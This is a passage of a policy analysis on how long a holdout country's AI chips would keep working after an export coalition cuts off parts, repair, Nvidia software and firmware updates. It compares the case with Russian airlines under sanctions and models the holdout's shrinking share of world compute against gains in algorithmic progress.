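The rule could also affect repairs. Under Part 736, licence exceptions such as RPL override only three of the ten general prohibitions, and the prohibition on forbidden uses and users isn't one of them. A replacement GPU for a data centre above the threshold would therefore seem to need a licence, unless the new rule makes an exception for it. If that reading is right, the United States can already withhold spare parts in a narrow set of cases, where operators rent to particular customers. Those operators can regain access to parts by turning those customers away.

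The threat is weaker for China, where Nvidia's sales have already stopped. The company said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping its licensed Hopper chips there, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At about $27,000 each, that would be nearly 90,000 chips. Their owners bought them legally, so these chips will be an early test of whether American support continues after sales end.

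### Russia's airliners since 2022

No country has yet lost all support for a large, legally bought stock of AI chips. The nearest well-documented case is Russian aviation. Russian airlines mostly flew Airbus and Boeing jets when Western countries stopped supplying aircraft, spare parts and maintenance after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. DW's *Sanctions* (2022) reported that commercial flights were still running nine months later, though some experts had expected them to collapse within two weeks.

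The number of Airbus and Boeing jets that Russian airlines were operating did fall by 14%, from 544 before the war to 467 a year into it, according to figures from the aviation data company Cirium in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russian airlines continue operations with western made fleet* (2023). *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia’s Commercial Aviation*, by the consultants Stewart, Sargent and Franzoni, puts the fall in the whole commercial fleet at 17% during 2022. A lack of parts can't explain all of the decline, because foreign leasing companies owned more than two-fifths of the Western jets and demanded them back, and the airlines had lost their routes to the West.

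The decline seems to have slowed after that first year. Airlines withdrew 58 aircraft in 2024 because of accidents or because they couldn't repair them, according to Dmitry Yadrov, the head of Russia's aviation agency, quoted in the Odessa Journal. That left 1,138, so the fleet shrank by about 5% that year. In October 2025 the largest airlines had 1,135 aircraft, of which 1,088 were active and about two-thirds were foreign-built, according to an intelligence service cited in Air Data News' *Russia turns to grounded Boeing 747s and other aging aircraft*.

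Other counts are much worse. Jetsetter Guide's *Sanctions Ground Fifth of Russian Aviation Fleet* reports that the newspaper Kommersant found 93 of 322 aircraft grounded in a sample of major airlines, and that the charter airline Azur Air was flying only 6 of its 23. These figures are hard to reconcile with the official count of 1,088 active aircraft. The official count may include any jet the airline still plans to fly, and the sample may overrepresent airlines with engine trouble. A count of chips in a holdout would have the same weakness, because a chip listed in an inventory may have failed months earlier and still be in its server.

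#### How the airlines kept flying

Russian airlines used the methods a holdout would use. Aeroflot arranged to take eight Boeings from a cargo company just to strip them for parts, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian aviation near collapse as spare parts run out* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Intelligence* reports a claim by Ukraine's military intelligence that Russians have even dismantled new aircraft. Airlines also revived retired jets and sent some Airbuses to Iran for maintenance.

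Imports through other countries took longer to arrange. Fliegerfaust's *Russia revives retired aircraft* cites a March 2022 Reuters report in which a Russian aviation official said China had refused to supply aircraft parts. By the fourth year of sanctions, Boeing and Airbus parts were reaching Russia through intermediaries in China, India, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia. JBizNews' *Russia's Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions* reports that many airlines were carrying nearly as many passengers as before the war. That may be too optimistic, since Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026) cites an Izvestia report that traffic fell in 2025 because the fleet had shrunk.

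Russia's greater failure was in building replacements. It planned to produce 127 new airliners between 2023 and 2025, but airlines had received 13 by January 2026, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Dusts Off Ukrainian-Designed, Soviet-Era Passenger Jets As Sanctions Bite*. As with chips, the sanctions did more harm by stopping new deliveries than by wearing down the existing fleet.

Forecasts for Russia's aircraft fleet have often been too gloomy, and many come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service warned in October 2025 that the fleet could more than halve by 2026. Yet *Russia's aviation industry has no replacement for western aircraft*, from the same agency, describes Yadrov's prediction that 339 aircraft will retire by 2030 as the most pessimistic scenario. Only 109 of those are foreign-built, or about 3% a year of the roughly 760 foreign-built aircraft.

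The harm to safety is harder to measure. Boeing and Airbus ended their technical support, and according to the Odessa Journal, aircraft missed the thorough inspections due about every two years and the deeper ones due every six to twelve years. But Yadrov's total of 58 doesn't separate aircraft lost in accidents from those that airlines couldn't repair.

#### Where the comparison fails

Safety is also the biggest difference between an airliner and a chip. The failure of a worn engine part can kill hundreds of people, so careful airlines replace such parts on a schedule, before they fail. A chip's owner can run it until it breaks and lose only some work. A holdout should therefore need fewer parts than an airline and has no reason to switch off a chip just because an inspection is overdue.

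Chips are also more vulnerable than airliners because one faulty server can interrupt a training run on thousands of chips, whereas grounding one airliner doesn't stop the others. Airlines can make up for lost aircraft by flying the rest for more hours a day, but a busy data centre already runs its chips around the clock. Chips also depend more than airliners on regular contact with their maker's software, which could give suppliers more leverage.

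Parts shortages in Russia have been harder on new planes than on old ones, and AI hardware would probably follow the same pattern. The airline S7 had about 32 Airbus A320neos out of service with engine problems and missing parts, while old Boeing 747s were relatively easy to bring back because Boeing had built more than 1,500 and parts were plentiful. Iran still flies a 747 that is nearly 50 years old. A ban on parts would likely do the most damage to the newest liquid-cooled racks and the least to eight-chip servers full of A100s and H100s, which are good enough to run trained models for customers who want to avoid screening.

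## What happens if software and firmware updates stop?

Even a working chip needs software, and Nvidia writes much of the software its chips run on. A coalition could order Nvidia to stop supplying new versions to a holdout. The installed copies would keep working, so the harm would build slowly as the old software became less suited to new models and newly discovered security flaws went unpatched.

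### From the model to the chip

Developers usually write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch, an open-source project that began at Meta. PyTorch supplies ready-made operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. To carry out an operation quickly, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program tuned for a particular kind of chip. Many kernels come from Nvidia's libraries, such as cuDNN, and programmers can write others with Nvidia's CUDA toolkit, which includes a compiler. A driver passes the work to the chip, which runs its own firmware.

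| Layer | Who maintains it | Open source? | Does an installed copy keep working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | AI developers | Often | Yes |
| PyTorch | An open project with many contributors | Yes | Yes |
| CUDA toolkit and libraries | Nvidia | Mostly not | Yes |
| Driver | Nvidia | Partly | Yes |
| Firmware | Nvidia | No | Yes |

The part of Nvidia's driver that runs inside the Linux operating system has an open version, but the part that applications call is still closed. According to *Nvidia Volta and Older GPUs Will Be Deprecated Post 580 Driver Releases* (vasudev-gm, 2025), a post on a personal blog, Nvidia has recommended the open version for chips of the Turing generation (2018) and later since its 560 series of drivers.

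A data centre that only rents out chips needs few of these layers itself. According to NVIDIA's driver documentation, the toolkit is generally optional on machines that only run applications, because an application usually comes with the parts of CUDA it needs. Foreign customers could therefore bring up-to-date software even if the operator couldn't get any.

The operator has to supply the driver, and an old driver limits what customers can run because each version of the CUDA toolkit requires a minimum driver version. Drivers 580 and 595 both run programs built with CUDA 13, the current major version, according to Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*. New major versions have come out about every two and a half years, so at that pace CUDA 14 would arrive in early 2028. Even then, Nvidia's compatibility packages let some older drivers run programs built with newer versions.

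### How long Nvidia supports a chip

Nvidia launched its Pascal chips in 2016 and its Volta chips in 2017. It dropped support for both in version 13.0 of its CUDA toolkit (*CUDA Toolkit Release Notes*, NVIDIA, September 2025). Programmers can't use CUDA 13 to build software for those chips, but existing programs still run on them. Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* advises developers who still support the chips to stay on toolkit 12.9 and driver 580.

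| | Pascal (P100) | Volta (V100) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2016 | 2017 |
| Last shipped | April 2019 | June 2020 to January 2022, depending on the version |
| Dropped from new CUDA toolkits | 2025, after 9 years | 2025, after 8 years |
| Last ready-made version of PyTorch | 2026, after 10 years | 2026, after 9 years |
| End of driver fixes | Mid-2028, after 12 years | Mid-2028, after 11 years |

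Support is shorter when counted from the date of sale. Someone who bought one of the last V100s in January 2022 got new toolkits for just over three and a half years.

The loss of ready-made PyTorch files is inconvenient for V100 owners, but they can still compile later versions themselves with an old toolkit, according to PyTorch's *Notice* (2026). The project still compiles one such version automatically so that its developers notice if a change breaks it. Nvidia forced part of the change by removing support for Volta, the V100's architecture, from its cuDNN library. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that continuing to support the old chips would have prevented the project from updating cuDNN.

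Nvidia hasn't announced when it will stop supporting Ampere (the A100) or Hopper (the H100). An older Nvidia table lists support for both as "ongoing", but it lists Pascal and Volta the same way, so the label is weak evidence of future support. Nvidia has made a firmer commitment for vGPU, paid software that divides a chip among several virtual machines. It promises subscribers at least six years of vGPU support after the last chip of a model ships, according to its *Hardware & Software Support and Lifecycle*.

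If the A100 and H100 follow the V100's timetable, new CUDA toolkits will drop the A100 in 2028 and the H100 in 2030. Driver fixes will end in 2031 for the A100 and 2033 for the H100. These dates are rough, because Nvidia dropped three generations at once in 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to drop CUDA support for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs* predicts that Turing will be dropped next.

Nvidia can also drop support for a chip from a software version it has already released. In November 2025 it supported the V100 in version 8.0 of AI Enterprise, its paid software package for businesses. It retroactively withdrew that support in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *End of Life Notices*. Owners could stay on version 7, which still supports the V100. The A100, H100, H200, H800 and H20 remain on the supported list.

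### A holdout stuck with 2026 software

Suppose the coalition stops all updates to the hypothetical holdout at the end of 2026. The holdout's 100,000 A100s and H100s use driver 595, CUDA 13.4 and PyTorch 2.14. On the day after the cut-off, every program that ran before still runs, including those that train new models.

Many new models would also run on the old software. A published model is mostly a large file of numbers and a fairly short program for using them. If the program combines operations that PyTorch already has, it can run immediately. Otherwise an engineer has to write the missing operation, but a simple version in ordinary PyTorch code may take only days.

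The harder job is making the new operation fast. A simple version may move data in and out of the chip's memory far more often than necessary, leaving the chip waiting much of the time. If missing kernels made all the holdout's chips 20% slower, it would lose as much computing power as it would from about eight years of breakages at a permanent loss rate of 2.7% a year. The holdout would also miss any improvements in Nvidia's later libraries. Huang credits such updates with lengthening chips' lives.

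Companies elsewhere will keep using A100s and H100s for years, and much of the code they write for those chips is open source. The holdout could download this code and adapt it to the old toolkit instead of writing every kernel itself. New code will stop appearing once most of the world has retired those chips, so a holdout's software problems are likely to be worse in the 2030s than in the first years after a cut-off.

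Smuggled chips would be a more immediate problem for a holdout. A driver from 2026 does not support a chip generation that Nvidia releases in 2028, so if the holdout smuggled in those chips, it would also need a newer driver.

#### Security flaws

According to Nvidia's *Driver Lifecycle*, the company supports each driver for one or three years, depending on its type, and issues security fixes during that time. Attackers can compare the fixed version with the old one to find the flaw, so a holdout that can't install the fix may be in more danger after the fix is released than before.

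The risk from unpatched flaws depends on who uses the machines. Attackers can exploit many driver flaws only if they can already run programs on the server. The risk is therefore lower for a government laboratory that runs its own code on an isolated network than for a cloud company that rents to strangers, where one customer might steal another's data or model.

The operator could reduce the risk by giving each customer whole servers and wiping them between rentals, but that would waste chips when a customer wanted fewer than the eight in a server. Unpatched flaws would therefore hurt a rental business more than a state project, which suits a coalition worried about unscreened customers. But a customer determined to avoid screening may accept an insecure server rather than identify itself.

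### Writing the software without Nvidia

Some AI companies have already reduced their dependence on Nvidia's software. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares an AI chip to a generator, whose maker can't control what the owner powers with it. It notes that Anthropic moved most of its computing from Nvidia's chips to other systems, including Amazon's Trainium chips, and that Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. It also cites DeepSeek's work on running its models on Chinese chips and Huawei's investment in making CUDA work on non-Nvidia chips.

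Anthropic and Google are weak precedents for a holdout, because Anthropic could buy computing power from suppliers who wanted its business and Google designed the TPU itself. A holdout can't move to Trainium or TPUs after a cut-off, because the coalition controls those as well. Huawei's chips are scarce and are an option mainly for China. Most holdouts would need to be able to write new software for their old Nvidia chips.

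DeepSeek has shown that a small company can do this. When it trained V3 on H800s with slowed links, its engineers used PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's chips, to write some of the code that moves data between chips, which made better use of the hardware. They still had Nvidia's compiler and driver, but a holdout would also have its installed copies of both.

Nvidia itself relies on open software. In May 2026 it dropped a component for running language models with TensorRT-LLM, its own software, from the current release of AI Enterprise. It tells customers to move to vLLM, an open-source alternative that a holdout could use just as well.

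The engineers would cost little compared with the value of the chips. A hundred engineers at an assumed $500,000 a year each would cost $50 million a year. If the holdout rented out 100,000 H100s around the clock at the November 2026 price of $2.95 an hour, it would earn about $2.6 billion a year. The engineers would pay for themselves if they made the chips 2% faster.

Hiring engineers who can write fast kernels could be harder than paying them. China has many, but a small country that has mostly rented out foreign-made machines may have hardly any. Its operators could hire abroad, unless the coalition also barred its own citizens from such work. Moving all software to a different make of chip is a much bigger task. Just Security calls the cost of switching significant but surmountable, though it gives no estimate.

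### Why old firmware keeps working

Firmware is the one layer that even excellent engineers may be unable to replace, because the manufacturer signs each version with a private key that it keeps secret. The matching public key, or a fingerprint of it, is built permanently into the chip.

At start-up, the chip uses the public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed even one bit of the firmware, the check fails and the chip doesn't run the firmware. Without the private key, a holdout can't produce a valid signature for firmware it has written or altered, so it can't fix a fault in the signed firmware. The volunteers who wrote Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia's graphics cards, couldn't get many cards from 2014 onwards to run at full speed because they lacked signed firmware to control the clock.

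If the manufacturer stops signing new firmware, the old version still works. The chip checks the signature itself, without contacting the manufacturer, and an ordinary signature has no expiry date, so a version that passed the check in 2026 will still pass in 2036. Some chips contain a counter that blocks older versions, but the counter advances only when the owner installs a newer one.

A manufacturer normally signs a single firmware file for all chips of the same model, so a file released to a lawful customer in Europe would also work on a holdout's chips. The holdout could even use the signature to check that nobody had tampered with a smuggled copy. To keep updates from one country, the manufacturer would have to tie each file to particular chips or withhold updates from everyone.

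A manufacturer could design firmware that needs regular renewal or that reports on the chip's use, but the owner of an older chip would first have to install it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the security features its monitoring scheme requires and may be impossible to retrofit.

### The back-door dispute of 2025

At the end of July 2025, shortly after Washington allowed sales of the H20 to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its chips. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that the chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

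Nvidia replied within a week in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports. In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argued that hackers would find and use any hidden control.

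His main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read the messages it encrypted. Researchers found serious flaws in it. He also rejected the comparison with software that wipes a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that software.

Nvidia also meant the post for politicians in Washington, who were considering tracking requirements for exported chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Nvidia published it in English and Chinese and urged American policymakers to drop such proposals.

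Both sides had something to gain. Nvidia wanted to sell H20s in China and to avoid new rules at home, while Beijing was encouraging its companies to buy domestic chips. The regulator's reported statement contained no technical evidence, and outsiders can't fully check Nvidia's denial because the firmware is closed.

The smuggled chips running in China are some evidence for Nvidia's side, since Washington would have had good reason to switch them off remotely if it could. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a government might save a secret switch for a war, and it might not be able to reach chips in an isolated data centre.

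The mere suspicion that an update could contain a hidden switch weakens the threat to withhold updates, because a government that suspects this may tell its data centres not to install them. It would then have chosen to accept the drawbacks of old software, and the coalition would have less to take away.

### Export rules for files anyone can download

American export rules already distinguish between fixing old software and improving it. Licence Exception TSU allows several kinds of software export without an individual licence. The conditions appear in eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, in the text in force in June 2026:

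- A company may send the minimum software needed to operate equipment that someone exported lawfully, but not its source code.
- It may send updates that only correct errors in lawfully exported software. They must go to the same recipient as the original and must not add capabilities.
- It may send mass-market software, which the public can buy without restriction and install without much help, to every country except those the United States classes as supporters of terrorism. Some encryption software is excluded.

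Under the second rule, Nvidia could send a security fix to a holdout that had bought its chips legally, but not a library with faster kernels for a new kind of model. The third rule might allow both. Which rule applies to CUDA or a driver depends on how the export regulations classify that software. Open-source code that anyone can download and share, such as PyTorch, is generally outside these controls and needs no licence.

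The first two rules don't cover smuggled chips. An Nvidia engineer who knowingly helped keep them running would probably also break the ban on servicing illegally exported goods. If the US government wanted to cut off lawful owners as well, it could withdraw the exception, as it could with the one for spare parts.

Enforcing a ban on downloads would be much harder. Nvidia offers drivers for the A100, H100, A800 and H800 on a public web page. Smugglers have to get every chip across a border, but a single copy of a driver is enough for all 100,000 chips in the holdout. Nvidia could require customers to prove their identity before downloading, but any lawful customer could pass the file on. If Nvidia stopped publishing drivers for Hopper chips altogether, it would hurt everyone who owns them and only inconvenience the few owners it meant to target.

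Paid software is easier to withhold because customers need an account to activate it. According to Cisco, the H200 NVL and two versions of the H100 come with a five-year subscription to Nvidia's business software, which the customer must activate. Nvidia could refuse to renew a holdout's subscription, but the free drivers and open-source tools would still cover most of what AI developers need.

A ban on technical help would be the easiest for a coalition to enforce. When a training job on thousands of chips keeps failing for no obvious reason, a large customer can ask Nvidia's engineers to investigate. A holdout can't download that help or share one copy among all its data centres, as it could with software. Nvidia knows which customers its engineers assist and would have to stop helping them if Washington told it to. Losing this help would matter most to a holdout attempting its first very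 large training run, and little to one that rents out single servers running models that already work.

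## How long does the installed stock keep the gap open?

Even without parts, repair or updates, a holdout's chips would wear out slowly, and most would still run years after a cut-off. How much that matters depends on whether the coalition fears the holdout's computing power relative to the rest of the world's or what the holdout can do with it in absolute terms. The same chips can become a trivial share of the world's computing power and still do more each year, as developers learn to get the same results from less computing.

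### A model in three steps

The first step applies the earlier breakdown formula to a starting stock *S*₀ with a permanent loss rate *d*. After *t* years the holdout has

working chips = *S*₀(1 − *d*)^*t*

plus any chips that arrive despite the cut-off. The second step compares that stock with the world's, which starts at *W*₀ and multiplies by *g* each year:

share of world total = *S*₀(1 − *d*)^*t* / (*W*₀ × *g*^*t*)

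The third step allows for better algorithms. If a given result takes *a* times less computing each year, the old chips gain in usefulness by the same factor. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by that gain:

effective compute = *S*₀(1 − *d*)^*t* × *a*^*t*

Suppose a holdout has 5% of the world's computing power at the cut-off and receives nothing afterwards. Based on sales up to the end of 2025, that is a million H100e, ten times the stock of the earlier hypothetical holdout if all of that holdout's chips were H100s. Let *d* be 9%, the loss rate if nobody could repair any of the chip faults seen in the Llama 3 run. Let *g* be 3.3, Epoch AI's growth trend since 2022, and let *a* be 3, a common estimate of algorithmic progress.

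| Years after the cut-off | Working chips | Share of world total | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 1 |
| 1 | 91% | 1.4% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.4% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.008% | 150 |

After three years the holdout still has three-quarters of its chips. They make up a thousandth of the world's computing power, but they can do work that would have required twenty times the original stock three years earlier.

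Half the chips are gone after a little over seven years, while the share halves in ln 2 / (ln *g* − ln(1 − *d*)) years, or about every 6.5 months. Effective compute grows instead, doubling about every eight months.

The share shrinks mainly because the world keeps installing other chips, and breakdowns have almost no effect on it. If no chip ever failed, the share would still halve every seven months. If workshops repaired 70% of faults, the share after three years would be 0.13% instead of 0.10%. Doubling the loss rate to 18% would lower it to 0.08%.

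For the same reason, stockpiling does little to maintain a holdout's share. A holdout that doubles its stock before the cut-off delays its fall to any given share by only 6.5 months. But it also has twice as many working chips as it would have had otherwise, and it keeps that advantage for as long as the chips last.

### If the rest of the world slows down

Annual growth by a factor of 3.3 is probably too high for the next three years. It would take the world total from 20 million H100e to about 720 million. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expects data centres to need 0.55 kilowatts per H100e in 2027. At that level, 720 million H100e would draw about 400 gigawatts, nearly a third of the generating capacity he projects for the United States.

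Dean forecast that the world's stock would grow 2.25 times a year until the end of 2027. His forecast has been slightly low so far, since he expected 18 million H100e by the end of 2025 and Epoch AI counts 20 million sold. After 2027, he expects a shortage of chip-making capacity to slow annual growth in chip production from 1.65 times to about 1.25 times. If chips still improve at his rate of 1.35 times a year, the world's stock would roughly double in 2028 and grow by a slightly smaller factor in 2029.

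Funding could also run short. Epoch AI puts spending on AI data centres and chips at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly. But the stock would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. If the world adds 33 million H100e in 2026 to reach 53 million, and then adds 33 million every year, it will have 152 million after three more years. The stock would then have grown by an average factor of 1.4 a year with no growth in annual chip sales.

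| Yearly growth of the world total | Where the figure comes from | Share halves every | Share after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 times | Capacity to run AI agents, late 2026 | 5 months | 0.04% |
| 3.3 times | Trend since 2022 | 6.5 months | 0.10% |
| 2.6 times | Approximate rate in late 2026 | 8 months | 0.21% |
| 2.25 times | Dean's forecast to 2027 | 9 months | 0.33% |
| 1.5 times | Close to flat chip sales | 17 months | 1.1% |

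In the slowest case, the holdout still loses more than three-quarters of its share in three years, so its share would fall fast even if the AI boom slowed from its recent pace.

### If some chips still get through

The worked example assumes a perfect cut-off, and here a small error matters a great deal. Suppose the holdout smuggles or makes a fraction *f* of all the new computing power that the world adds each year. Its share then changes according to

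next year's share = [(1 − *d*) × this year's share + *f*(*g* − 1)] / *g*

If one chip in a hundred leaks to the holdout (*f* = 1%) and the other values stay the same, its share falls from 5% to 2.1% after one year, 1.3% after two and 1.05% after three. It would eventually settle just below 1%. After three years, the holdout has ten times the share it would have had under a perfect cut-off, and 7.5 times as many H100e as it started with. The leak helps the holdout far more than repairing every fault would.

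Smuggling in a constant amount each year helps less. If the holdout gets chips equal to 20% of its original stock every year, its stock grows by 30% in three years instead of shrinking by a quarter, but its share still falls to 0.18%. To protect its share, a holdout has to keep increasing its illegal imports as fast as the rest of the world increases its legal ones.

Smuggling may have done something like that for China for a time. Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled, about 3% of the AI computing power sold worldwide through the end of 2025. Dean expected China to keep about 12% of the world's computing power until 2027 because he assumed weak US enforcement of export controls and rising Chinese chip production. Epoch's later figures show Chinese companies' share falling. If Huawei's output drops to 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, domestic chips alone would keep China's share near 1%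 at most.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Effective compute is much harder to predict than the share, because researchers disagree widely about *a*. Most measure how much less computing it takes each year to train a model as good as an earlier one. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the common estimate of 3 times a year comes from language models trained between 2012 and 2023, and its 95% range runs from 1.5 to 64. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

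Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to cover more recent models. They combined scores on 38 tests into a single capability number *C* for each of 179 models, and assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the computing used for training, *k* is how strongly capability responds to it, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so *b* stays fixed and the differences between them reveal *k*. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

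That result depends heavily on a dozen Llama models. Using *k* from the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Ho and colleagues report an overall range of 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, estimates how fast the computing needed for a given capability falls after some developer first reaches it. This is closer to what a coalition would worry about. Later developers have an easier job because they know the capability is possible and can train on text that the first model writes. For each level of capability, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with record-low computing. The requirement falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average.

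The lines range from a factor of about 2 a year to a factor of 30,000. In the comments on the full post, a critic called this a sign of an unreliable method and pointed out that developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. But the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a factor of about 13, compared with 20 for the post's forecast. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also fit a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

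Experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using a public recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Updating the recipe and text together made training 1.57 times as efficient each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual inventions on small models and extrapolated to large ones. They estimated that training became 2.1 times as efficient each year.

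| Source | Yearly gain | Range | Effective compute after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 1.49–1.65 | 3 times the start |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | no overall range | 7 times |
| Common estimate for pre-training | 3 times | 1.5–64 | 20 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1–50 | 160 times |
| Epoch AI, one author's best guess | 10 times | 2–50 | 750 times |
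| MIRI, for catching up | 20 times | 2–200 | 6,000 times |

The last column again assumes that the holdout loses 9% of its chips a year. The entries in that column vary by a factor of two thousand, while the shares in the growth table vary by a factor of about thirty.

Agreement between some of the estimates is only weak evidence that they are right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of 3 or 4 times a year and argues that they describe different things. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running finished models, which fell largely because developers trained small models to imitate large ones, a technique called distillation.

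Effective compute rises under all the central estimates, because they all put *a* above 1.1, which is enough to make up for losing 9% of the chips each year. The timing is uncertain. Suppose a dangerous model needs ten times the holdout's effective compute at the cut-off. The holdout gets there in six and a half years if *a* is 1.57, in 2.3 years if it is 3, and in under ten months if it is 20. If none of its chips broke, the holdout would take 2.1 years with *a* at 3, so the breakdowns give the coalition about two and a half more months.

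### Gains that old chips might miss

Industry-wide averages may overstate how much a holdout gains from better algorithms, because some improvements help only in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they found that all the improvements since 2012 together cut the computing needed by a factor of 3,360. Two improvements that depend on the size of the training run account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs, the total gain may be a factor of only about 20.

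A developer who trains ever larger models therefore benefits from old inventions as well as new ones. A holdout with a frozen stock keeps the gains that apply at its own scale, which may be large if it has a million H100e, but it can't increase them by training at a larger scale. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the only change from year to year is that the training runs get bigger. Efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

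In the worst case, a holdout would gain only from better model recipes, which Patel and Han put at 1.24 times a year. Its effective compute after three years would then be 1.4 times the starting level.

There are good reasons to doubt that the figure is so low. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI points out that models improved over a recent year though the computing used to train them grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale does. In Patel and Han's experiment, data contributed a 12-fold gain over six years, and model recipes only a 3.7-fold gain. A holdout can download public data as easily as anyone else. However, Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models than for small ones.

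Old chips also gain less from methods that rely on 4-bit arithmetic or very large memory. Secrecy could slow a holdout further. If coalition companies held back each new method for a year, starting on the day of the cut-off, the holdout's effective compute after three years would be 7 times the starting level instead of 20 times. Distillation makes secrecy less effective, because a developer can train a new model on an existing model's answers without knowing how the existing one was trained. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Coalition companies could refuse to serve customers in the holdout, but they can't withdraw models that people have already downloaded.

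### Which measure fits which worry

Better algorithms help actors with a lot of computing power as well as those with little. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more actors afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets every actor get more out of its existing budget. The actor with the most computing power therefore reaches a new capability first, and is well ahead again by the time others can afford it.

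For a coalition that fears a rival at the frontier, the holdout's share is the measure that matters, and the holdout looks even weaker when compared with the leading developer. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a holdout with a million would have been a respectable rival, with 59% as much computing power. But OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. After three more years at that rate, OpenAI would have 109 million H100e, and the holdout's remaining 750,000 would be less than 1% of that. Epoch AI doubts that leading companies can outgrow the rest of the industry for long, because they would eventually use most of the world's chips. Even if OpenAI's computing power grew by a factor of only 2.25 a year, the holdout would have just 4% as much after the same three years.

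If the coalition fears one particular capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, the relevant measure is whether the holdout has enough effective compute to train a model with that capability, not its share of compute. Better models elsewhere don't make the weapon less deadly, though other countries may use them for defence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies the common estimate that the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year. A model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. By this measure, a frozen stock of chips becomes more dangerous the longer the coalition waits.

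Splitting the stock between many buildings gives only limited protection. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at training one model across distant data centres. In their example, twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each do the work of one site with 100,000. They suggest that a government trying to hide a forbidden training run could easily afford 30% more for such an arrangement.

The number of working chips is the best guide for customers who want to run finished models or rent chips without identifying themselves. These customers don't need to keep up with the frontier, and they may not need to train anything. If a dangerous model is already available to download, the holdout mainly supplies the machines to run it. Three years after the cut-off, 750,000 H100e would be enough for about 370 customers to each rent as many chips as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

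Better algorithms help these customers as well. The efficiency of running open models has improved about threefold a year, apart from chip improvements. At that pace, the surviving chips could handle twenty times as many requests after three years, at a given quality of answer, as the full stock could at the start. Breakdowns alone would take more than seven years to halve the number of chips available to unscreened customers. The gap in coverage lasts longest for the customers that screening is meant to catch.

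### How long can a government afford to refuse?

A cut-off hurts the holdout mostly by preventing growth. If the holdout would otherwise have kept its 5% share, then after one year it has 28% of the computing power it could have had, after two years 8%, and after three years 2%.

How much a cut-off hurts depends on what the government wants. A government that wants to compete at the frontier would feel the loss almost at once, because its share falls by nine-tenths in 21 months. Elected governments usually face voters every four or five years, so the leaders who refused would still be in office when their national AI companies fell too far behind to catch up. If they expect that, the threat of a cut-off may be enough to persuade them.

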